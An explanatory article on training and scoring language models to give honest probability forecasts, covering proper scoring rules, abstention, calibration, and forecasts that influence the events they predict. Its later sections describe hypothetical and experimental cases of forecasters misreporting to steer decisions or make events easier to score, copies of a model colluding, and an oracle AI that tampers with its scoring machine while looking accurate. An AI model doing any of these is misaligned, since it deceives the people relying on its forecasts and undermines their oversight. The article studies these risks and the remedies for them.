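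Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71 to 61 per cent, but raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost a point. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who judged by accuracy would have rejected the change for all four. Developers have few other measures to use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the research, found only one evaluation on the popular leaderboards that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

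The experiment shows the direction of the incentive, but not how much of models' guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. They expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, before any reward is used, if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once.

### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence that the answer was right. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward is

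*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best confidence is therefore *p*, and the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Many similar rewards lack at least one of these properties. Suppose the best available answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The table compares giving that answer at 60 per cent confidence with giving a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence.

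| Reward | Best answer, 60% confidence | Deliberate error, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Right or wrong plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |
| Right or wrong plus Brier score | 0.36 | 0 |

With the Brier score alone, a model scores best by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. The logarithmic score has the same fault even when a right answer earns an extra point, because the expected penalty for honest uncertainty is larger than the expected gain from that point when the model is less than about 65 per cent sure. The right-or-wrong reward favours the answer most likely to be right, but it is the same whatever confidence the model states.

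Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many of the answers uncertain. In a separate run, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of right answers across the bands.

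| | Untrained | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics: accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics: calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA-trained models on six other tests: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Same six tests: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

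The Brier term greatly improved calibration and barely reduced accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from a prompt to think about uncertainty. When the researchers gave that prompt to the model with the right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

An error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, though, because a model can be well calibrated without knowing which of its answers are right. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always stated 62.1 per cent confidence would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, so it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well. A second model that learned to grade the first one's answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07. On the six other tests, the Brier-trained model's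 calibration error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA, so much of what it had learned about its own reliability applied only to familiar questions.

### Five strictly proper rules compared

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, so in theory the choice between them should hardly matter. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and tested it on 965 others. For each question the model saw summaries of articles published before a cutoff date. Each run took 200 steps, with 32 questions a step and eight forecasts per question, so it covered 6,400 questions, less than one full pass through the training set.

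Two of the rules were the Brier and logarithmic scores. A third, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the two outcomes' squared probabilities. The other two, from the beta family, let a designer choose where the rule's convex curve bends most, and so where the rule penalizes misreports most. Beta(2,8) concentrates the penalty on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50 per cent.

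| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | −0.513 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | −0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | −0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | −0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | −0.554 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | −0.559 |

Training under each of the five rules improved the model's Brier score, and the improvements are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. The events happened 28.5 per cent of the time, so a forecaster who answered 28.5 per cent to every question would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model beat it by 0.039, so training with the Brier rule more than doubled the model's advantage.

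The differences between the rules are much less certain, because Turtel and colleagues trained with most of them only once. They repeated the training three times each for the Brier and logarithmic rewards, changing only the random starting point. The Brier-trained models scored from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the top four rules in the table. On average, the models trained with the logarithmic reward did slightly better even on the Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and they had a lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066).

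Only the result for Beta(8,8) differs clearly from the others, and the shape of its curve may explain why. The curve bends about 1,300 times as sharply at 50 per cent as at 10 per cent, so the rule barely penalises errors among low forecasts. Most of the events didn't happen, and low forecasts were common. A firm that could calculate the loss from misreporting would still report honestly, however small that loss was. But training has to find the honest forecast from noisy samples, and such a small loss provides very little signal. This is only one run, however, and the model also wrote much longer answers under Beta(8,8), about 2,700 tokens (word fragments) each against 360 under the spherical score.

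Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias, less random variation and better use of information. Models trained with the Brier reward improved more through better use of information, while those trained with the logarithmic reward improved more through reduced bias and variation. This difference was consistent across the repeated runs. However, the two sets of models were, on average, equally good at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened, an ability that better use of information would be expected to improve.

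### How training can change the rule

A developer may alter a proper rule when turning it into a training signal. For instance, developers limit the logarithmic score because its penalty can be infinite. Turtel and colleagues treat any forecast below 0.1 per cent as 0.1 per cent, and any above 99.9 per cent as 99.9 per cent. If the evidence supports a one-in-a-million chance, every report from zero to 0.1 per cent then earns the same score. At the extremes the rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, as with a tolerance band.

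Ye and colleagues show that a slightly different limit makes the score improper. Their version does not change the report, but if the reported probability of the actual outcome was below 0.1 per cent, it calculates the score using 0.1 per cent instead. A forecaster who believes an event has a one-in-2,000 chance then does best to report zero. If the event happens, the score is the same as for an honest report, and if it doesn't, the score is slightly better. The average gain is only 0.0005 points, but the forecast changes from "very unlikely" to "impossible". Their main experiments use the Brier score, which needs no limit.

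A larger distortion comes from normalisation. GRPO, the most common training method for this work, subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score and then divides by the spread of scores in the group. Subtracting the average is harmless because it makes the average adjustment a little smaller without changing its direction, but dividing by the spread causes the distortion.

Suppose the evidence supports 20 per cent and the model produces two forecasts, 18 and 22 per cent. If the event happens, the higher forecast has the better Brier score, by 0.064. If it doesn't, the lower one is better by 0.016. The second case is four times as likely, so the two advantages cancel,

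0.2 × 0.064 = 0.8 × 0.016,

and training leaves the forecasts around 20 per cent. Dividing by the spread makes both advantages the same size. The lower forecast now wins four times out of five by the same margin as it loses the fifth, so training pushes forecasts down, and goes on pushing until they reach zero. When the forecasts in a group are close together, the division in effect turns the Brier score into the linear score, which rewards only reports of 0 and 100 per cent.

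Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this result and find that the division can also flatten forecasts when there are several possible outcomes. In their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme. With the logarithmic reward, models trained without the division had a Brier score of 0.687, compared with 0.779 for those trained with it, on the multi-outcome scale from 0 (best) to 2. The outcome rated most likely came true about equally often in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the damage.

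Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Like a side payment, this favours forecasts close to what the original model would have said. Suppose the evidence supports 10 per cent, the original model would say 40, and the penalty is a quarter of the squared distance from 40. The best report under the Brier score is then 16 per cent. The actual penalty applies to all the words the model writes, so its effect on the forecast is harder to calculate. Turtel and colleagues left out both this penalty and the division by the spread to preserve the scoring rule's incentive.

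### Missing evidence and poor reporting

Ye and colleagues also measured how much training narrowed AlphaBet's information gap (evidence not found) and its reporting gap (evidence not reflected in the forecast). They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecasts made on several dates before each event, and tested it on 230 later events. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Assigning every outcome the same probability would have given a score of 0.771.

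To find the source of the improvement, the researchers saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had each found. They then had both models forecast from each set without further research.

| Forecasting model | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

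With the same forecaster, the trained model's articles improved the score by about 0.015. Models from two other companies also forecast slightly better with these articles, so they were more useful in general, not just to the model that chose them. With the same articles, the trained forecaster improved the score by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from reporting.

The last column shows that some of that gain did not come from reading the articles. Without them, the untrained model did worse than a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability, so it must have been more confident than its knowledge justified. Training brought it roughly to the level of equal probabilities, an improvement of about 0.035. The rest of the reporting gain may come from better reasoning about the articles, so the experiment can't show how much of the original gap was misreporting in the sense that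 applies to a wind firm.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model comes closer to the firm's position if the prompt states the scoring rule and leaves it to decide whether to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* and abstaining earns nothing, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

*L* / (1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 1, the threshold for answering is 50 per cent; with 9 it is 90 per cent, and with 100 it is 99 per cent. A model that followed the rule would abstain more as the penalty rose. Its stated confidence in each answer should stay the same, because a larger penalty doesn't change the chance of an error.

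In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 on school mathematics, graduate science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. The models' stated confidence stayed flat, as it should, but their abstention rate hardly changed either. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 per cent. At penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 91 per cent, yet GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

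The researchers then used a formula to compare each model's stated confidence with the threshold and decide whether to answer, instead of leaving that decision to the model. This reduced losses for all ten models on the hardest test. None of them reached zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was too high.

Kalai and colleagues got a more encouraging result from four leading models on SimpleQA. Their prompt stated the threshold itself, and the models abstained more as it rose from 0 to 50, 75 and 90 per cent. At 75 and 90 per cent, however, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. The difference from Wang and colleagues' result may be due to the different models and questions in the two studies. The wording of the prompt probably doesn't explain it, since a small test that stated penalties instead of thresholds gave similar results.

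Even a rise in abstention can be misleading. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models using Kalai and colleagues' wording, with and without an extra line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75 per cent, the extra line raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. But raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models responded to the form of the prompt and not to the stakes, like a wind firm that changes its schedule whenever the operator redesigns the form but ignores the imbalance price.

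A model might ignore the threshold because it can't judge its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the rule. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. These two could apply a threshold to a stated probability, but when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, the same rise in the threshold increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

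Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained one of the models to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50 and 90 per cent, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31 per cent of questions at a threshold of 50 per cent but only 17 per cent at 30 per cent, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, with 64, 27 and 5 per cent answered at thresholds of 30, 50 and 75 per cent. But adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer 93 per cent at the 75 per cent threshold, so what it had learned still depended on the wording of the prompt.

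*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explicitly told 11 leading models to maximise their expected reward, told them the penalties, which ran up to 100 points, and let them answer "I don't know". Moon reports that the stated penalties had only a partial effect on how often the models abstained. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each penalty, those models did better at high penalties than a threshold applied from outside the model. That is what one would expect if a rule shapes a model mainly through training. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow stated rules better.

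### What guessing rates measure

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of refusing. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), this rate was 81 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 26 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku when the test began.

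How to interpret the gap depends on whether the prompt explains the scoring. If the prompt says that wrong answers lose points and refusals don't, a high rate suggests that the model guesses even when refusing would be expected to score better. If the prompt doesn't mention scoring, the rate reflects a habit from training, and adding one sentence to the prompt might change it, as Moon's extra line did.

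A lower hallucination rate is not always better either. The test's main index is zero when a model gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure on each of ten questions. It should answer all ten, and will get about four wrong. Although it followed the rule perfectly, its hallucination rate is then 100 per cent, because it answered every question that it didn't get right, instead of declining.

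At the other extreme, a model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer almost every question it finds difficult, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy. On Artificial Analysis's later leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 got 39 per cent of questions right and Claude 4.5 Haiku only 16 per cent. Given their hallucination rates, GPT-5 answered about 49 per cent of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22 per cent. Haiku therefore scores slightly higher on right answers minus wrong ones, at −6 against −10, despite having fewer than half as many right answers.

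### Why calibration doesn't prove honesty

A model can be calibrated without being honest, because calibration is measured over groups of forecasts, while honesty depends on whether each forecast matches what the model believes. On Turtel and colleagues' test questions, a model that said 28.5 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated, whatever it knew about the individual events. A model could also hide part of what it knew and stay calibrated, for example by reporting 30 per cent for a set of events when it had reason to put half of them at 10 per cent and half at 50. Its Brier score would worsen by 0.04, but a developer who saw only forecasts and outcomes could not tell whether the model was hiding knowledge or lacked it.

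False reports on a few chosen questions would be even harder to detect. If a model moved its forecast 40 percentage points away from its belief on one question in a hundred, its average Brier score would worsen by 0.0016. That is about a third of the gap between the best and worst scores of Turtel and colleagues' three Brier-trained models, which differed only by chance. A wind farm that exaggerated only when it expected curtailment could go undetected in much the same way.

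To test honesty directly, a researcher needs evidence of what the model believes besides its report, such as its behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures a model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeats the questions with the option to abstain. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention and, in one model, helped to cause it. But the models departed from the thresholds in their instructions. GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent, which meant it should answer unless it was almost certain to be wrong.

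The link between stated confidence and answering was much weaker in Moon's own models. They answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. For a consistent model, the difference would be 100 points. The stated confidence could have been false, or the models could have had somewhat accurate internal estimates of their chances and not used them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their results.

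Damani and colleagues also checked whether their models' confidence reports contradicted one another. They asked each model the same question repeatedly and added up its average confidence in each rival answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100 per cent. For the model trained with the Brier term, the total was close to 100 on HotpotQA but often higher on other subjects. At least some of that model's reports therefore can't have been coherent probabilities, though they were closer to coherent than those of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

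Damani and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal numbers whether its answer is right. On HotpotQA, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 69 per cent for the Brier-trained model's stated confidence. The comparison with stated confidence is imperfect because they fitted the probe to a different model, one trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Other research they cite has found internal signals of error that don't appear in a model's output. Even an accurate probe would show only that the model contains the information, and calling that information the model's belief would require a further argument.

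The best evidence that the Spanish wind farms' forecasts were dishonest was that their bias disappeared and returned with the incentive. Wang and colleagues' experiment similarly changed the stakes while keeping the questions the same, and the models' stated confidence didn't change. This would be good evidence of honesty if the models responded to incentives, but the penalty also had no effect on whether they chose to answer.

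## Forecasts that change the event they predict

A newspaper that predicts a bank's failure may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, and the bank may then fail because of the forecast. Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes the probability of the event it predicts. The usual proof that honest forecasts score best doesn't cover performative forecasts, because it assumes that the forecaster's belief stays the same whatever they report. The proof therefore depends on McCarthy's 1956 assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event.

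When a forecaster's belief depends on what they report, an honest forecast is one that is still right after people have heard it. Suppose announcing a probability *r* makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.6*r*. Announcing 30 per cent makes the probability 38 per cent, so the forecast is wrong as soon as it is public. Only a forecast of 50 per cent stays right.

| Report | Probability after the announcement | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected Brier penalty |
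|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

An ordinary forecaster can't change the penalty for uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), but this one can reduce it by making the event more predictable. Here, the honest report has the highest expected penalty of any report. A report of 100 per cent, for example, is 20 points too high, which adds 0.04, but it reduces the penalty for uncertainty by 0.09.

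### Why some dishonesty usually pays

In the example, the report strongly influences the probability. If each point added to the report moved the probability by less than half a point, and 50 per cent were still the self-consistent report, then 50 per cent would be the best report. But 50 per cent is a special case. Suppose the self-consistent report is 70 per cent and each point added to the report raises the probability by only 0.2 points. The forecaster's best report is then 76.7 per cent, which makes the probability 71.3 per cent.

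As with side payments, a very small departure from honesty barely reduces accuracy. But it changes the event's probability in direct proportion to its size, which makes the event easier or harder to predict. Some departure therefore improves the forecaster's expected score. Under the Brier rule, the exceptions are when the event's self-consistent probability is 50 per cent, because a small shift from there barely changes the uncertainty, and when the forecast has no influence on the event at the self-consistent probability.

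Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for every strictly proper rule, there is some form of influence under which the only self-consistent report doesn't score best. This is true even if the influence is weak enough that any change in the report changes the probability by a smaller amount. They also show that if a smooth form of influence is drawn at random, the chance that an honest report scores best is zero, leaving aside reports of 0 and 100 per cent.

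Forecasts can also make an event less predictable. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If a candidate has an 80 per cent chance before any forecast, announcing 80 per cent lowers it to 69 per cent in this model. Chan finds that a forecaster scored by a proper rule would understate the favourite's chance. Chan measures the understatement from the original 80 per cent, but that forecast is wrong once it is public. The self-consistent forecast, which remains accurate after it is announced, is about 73 per cent. The best report under the Brier rule is about 68 per cent, which is twelve points below the original chance and about five below the self-consistent forecast. By the stricter standard of self-consistency, only those five points are dishonest.

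Chan considers audits as a remedy, with a fine for any misreport they uncover. In the 70 per cent example, an expected fine equal to the squared misreport would cut the overstatement from 6.7 points to 2.5. A larger fine would cut it further, but never to zero. Paying the forecaster a flat fee and keeping the audits would make honesty optimal, because the forecaster could then gain nothing by changing the event. But an auditor would need to know roughly the right probability, and Chan doubts that anyone could impose a comparable fine on an algorithm.

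### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on how dishonest the best report can be. Under the Brier rule, the gap between the report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50 per cent. If each one-point change in the report moves the probability by 0.2 points, the gap can't exceed 10 points.

Their simulations reach this limit for influences up to 0.5, where the largest gap is 25 points. With stronger influences the gap shrinks, because the report can't go beyond 0 or 100 per cent while the probability keeps moving towards the report.

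They also simulated 948 random ways a forecast could influence an event with five possible outcomes. The gap averaged 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, and was usually far below the theoretical limit. This shows that large errors aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but the simulated influences weren't chosen to resemble those of real forecasts.

A designer can shrink the error for yes-or-no events by choosing a different rule. In terms of the curve G that generates a proper rule, the best report exceeds the resulting probability by

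influence × G′(*r*) / G″(*r*),

unless it is 0 or 100 per cent. The designer therefore needs a curve that bends sharply compared with its slope. An exponential curve has this property everywhere. If its slope is *e*²⁰ʳ, the gap is the influence divided by 20. In the opening example, the best report becomes 57.5 per cent and the resulting probability 54.5, so the error falls from 20 points to 3.

However, this curve makes the stakes extremely uneven. A small misreport near 90 per cent is penalised about nine million times as heavily as the same misreport near 10 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They warn that a model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. Even the Beta(8,8) rule, whose stakes are much less uneven, gave the worst results in the training comparison described earlier.

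For events with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence on the event is weak, the smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

An honest forecaster may have more than one honest forecast to choose from. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's customers react to the forecast so that a announced 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a bank run would each be correct. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10 and 90 per cent, so the forecaster has no incentive to prefer 10 per cent, which would probably save the bank. Under the exponential rule above, the forecaster would score best with a forecast near 90 per cent.

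### Forecasts for each possible action

Some events have no honest forecast. Boeken and colleagues give the example of officials who impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50 per cent. If distancing always prevents the wave and a wave always comes without it, every forecast of the chance of a wave is wrong. But a forecast conditional on the action, that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it, is right whatever the officials decide.

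This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If the public reads the forecast and stays home without being told to, the forecast for "no distancing" again changes the outcome it predicts.

Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to lie. Suppose a forecaster finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. It can announce a terrible jam there, so that drivers take Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecaster scores well on Route B, and nobody learns that the forecast for Route A was false.

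In 2010, Othman and Sandholm gave the example of a hospital that chooses whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast cure rate. Treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 25 per cent. An honest forecaster leads the hospital to choose A and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that A cures only 20 per cent, the hospital chooses B and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The false forecast halves the patient's chance of a cure, but nobody can check it because A is not used. Only the forecast for B can be checked, and it is correct.

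Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, then examine ways to change what the forecaster earns.

One remedy is for the hospital to choose treatments partly at random. Suppose it gives the treatment with the better forecast to 90 per cent of patients and the other to 10 per cent, then divides each penalty by the patient's probability of getting the treatment they received. This multiplies penalties for the rarer treatment by ten, which exactly offsets the one-in-ten chance of applying them. The expected penalty is 0.44 for honest forecasts and 0.53 for the lie about A, whichever treatment the hospital favours. Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2011. The hospital must know the probabilities and must sometimes give a treatment it believes is worse.

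Another way is to observe the same forecast and action several times. If *n* patients receive a treatment, the hospital can compare the forecast with the share who recover and charge

(forecast − share)² − share × (1 − share)/(*n* − 1).

On average, the subtracted term removes the part of the error that comes from chance and leaves the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The forecaster therefore no longer gains from making the outcome more predictable. In the opening example, the expected charge would be zero for a report of 50 per cent and 0.04 for a report of 0 or 100 per cent.

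This method needs at least two outcomes for each action it scores, which is feasible for patients but not for a single election. It would also fail to penalize the lie about treatment A if the hospital never used A, though the forecaster would no longer gain from the lie. Boeken and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data.

The hospital could instead reward the forecaster for cures, so that both want the best treatment chosen. A bonus for accuracy then keeps the forecast for the chosen treatment honest, as long as the bonus is too small to make a worse treatment attractive. In the example, one point for a cure and a bonus of up to 0.2 would work, because A's advantage is worth 0.25. This requires no randomness, but the hospital has to put a value on every result and know the smallest difference between treatments. Valuing results is easy for cures but much harder for, say,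 economic policy.

### The curtailed wind farm

A high declaration from a British wind farm can help cause the farm's curtailment, which removes the evidence needed to check the declaration. The forecast for Route A has the same problem, because it also prompts the action that determines what people can observe.

The declaration doesn't change the wind. It is effectively already a conditional forecast of what the farm would produce if the operator let it run.

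The motives differ, however, because the traffic forecaster lies to get an easier question and a better score, while the farm gains from compensation. The farm would profit from an inflated declaration even if it didn't affect the operator's decision.

This difference limits what randomness could achieve. The earlier farm with a 90 per cent chance of curtailment profited most by overstating its forecast by 105 MWh, because it faced the penalty only a tenth of the time. If the operator let the farm run in a random tenth of periods and multiplied the penalty by ten, the most profitable overstatement would fall to 10.5 MWh. The larger penalty would make up for the periods when the forecast couldn't be checked, but the farm would still gain from overstating because it would still be compensated for curtailment. The test would also cost money, because the operator would have to let some farms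 run when the lines were full or keep some line capacity idle for the purpose.

### Forecasters scored against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids both randomness and payment for results by using at least two forecasters. Each earns its own score minus the average score of the others. If one steers the hospital towards an easier question, the others' scores rise too, so the gain cancels out.

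In the treatment example, suppose the hospital believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each treatment. If one forecaster claims that A cures 20 per cent and the other honestly says 50, the hospital still chooses A. The liar's expected Brier penalty is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses 0.09 to the honest forecaster. If both lie, the hospital chooses B and they tie. But either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A, so it isn't stable for both to lie.

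Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, though the method doesn't always penalise them for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that use this kind of competition achieve this result, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

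With two forecasters, a decision-maker who believes the more favourable forecast ignores half of what they said. Averaging the two forecasts also works, but with three or more forecasters, all of them might understate how good the best action is, and no single forecaster could raise the average enough to change the decision.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than the others, it may gain by steering the decision towards the option it knows more about. Suppose both forecasters know that A cures 50 per cent of patients. One knows that B cures 30 per cent, while the other thinks B cures 45 per cent. The hospital averages their forecasts. If both are honest, it chooses A and they tie. If the better-informed forecaster claims that A cures only 20 per cent while its rival stays honest, the average for A falls to 35 per cent, below B's 37.5.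 The hospital then chooses B, and the liar wins by 0.02.

The online discussion *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* considered whether competing forecasters might try to make the world less predictable. Forecasters with equal knowledge would gain nothing by doing so, but one with better information would gain wherever its rivals predict badly.

The proofs also assume that each forecaster treats its rivals' reports as fixed. A group can't gain at the expense of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them, because that forecaster's average score is never below zero. But if all the forecasters collude, their scores add up to zero whatever they say, so a small outside reward could determine which action they recommend. Copies of a single model would have the same problem if they always gave the same answer and each could predict that the others would match it.

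Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker used the networks' forecasts to choose an action. The training calculation included each forecast's effect on that choice, so that the networks could learn to steer it.

Networks trained without competition learned to steer the decision-maker. Their forecasts for the chosen actions became the most accurate in the experiment, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained against a competitor kept improving in both accuracy and usefulness. Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and did so faster when the two competing forecasts differed.

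Those differences came from randomly switching off parts of one network. That tests whether the method tolerates noise, but not what happens when a forecaster has private knowledge it could exploit.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose rewarding an AI only for forecasts that cannot influence the outcome. Most of the time, people read the AI's forecast and the AI earns nothing for it. Occasionally, at random, a system hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The AI therefore does best by reporting the probability that the event would have if nobody read the forecast.

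An event's probability when no forecast is announced can be the wrong probability to give readers. Suppose the event in the opening example has a 40 per cent chance if nobody announces anything. The AI reports 40 per cent, people read the forecast, and the chance rises to 44 per cent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. To be correct after publication, the forecast would have had to be 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

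This kind of error is welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want a prediction of danger to keep the danger from happening. They therefore need a forecast of what would happen if nobody were warned.

The method requires someone to measure the outcome even when nobody has read the forecast. An AI that predicts whether a treatment will work can be scored only if a hospital tries the treatment without seeing the prediction. After the first answer is hidden, nobody may ask another AI the same question, because the second answer could influence the event.

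This is hard to guarantee when several organisations run such systems. A comment in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gives the hypothetical example of several groups that each build such a system to predict the stock market. If they hide forecasts at different times, each system learns from prices that the others' published forecasts have moved. To avoid this, the groups would need to hide their forecasts at the same times.

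The same discussion raises a more basic objection, that the scoring system is a physical machine that a capable AI might tamper with. Training might produce an AI that seeks a good recorded score instead of an accurate forecast, and it would behave just like an AI that seeks accuracy until it had an opportunity to tamper. Hiding the forecast until scoring begins makes tampering harder, but this is a security measure, and the proof assumes that the system is secure. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* similarly concludes that the design can be much safer, but only to the extent that the AI disregards the consequences of its answers.

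### Whether trained models would do this

The theorems describe a forecaster that knows how its announcements affect events and chooses the report with the best expected score. The experiments used small networks in invented worlds, and Hudson's networks learned to steer events because the training calculation rewarded it. None of this work reports a deployed language model changing events to improve its score.

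Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to influence outcomes through its forecasts. The language models described earlier were trained on events their forecasts couldn't affect. Their training also compared several forecasts with the same outcome, so it couldn't reward any of them for changing that outcome.

A model trained on events it had influenced could still become honest. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains it to match the frequencies observed after its last forecasts. In the opening example, a model that starts at zero would move to 20 per cent, then 32, 39 and 44, approaching 50. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods settle on self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions, because each step treats the outcome as fixed.

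Hudson lists several ways steering could still arise. A model might compare the expected scores of possible answers before giving one. It might learn from past events to aim for a good score, then apply that aim once it can influence events. Or developers might choose between models by their live results. In the opening example, a model that always announced 100 per cent would score 0.05 more per question than an honest one, so a developer who kept the higher scorer would discard the honest model.

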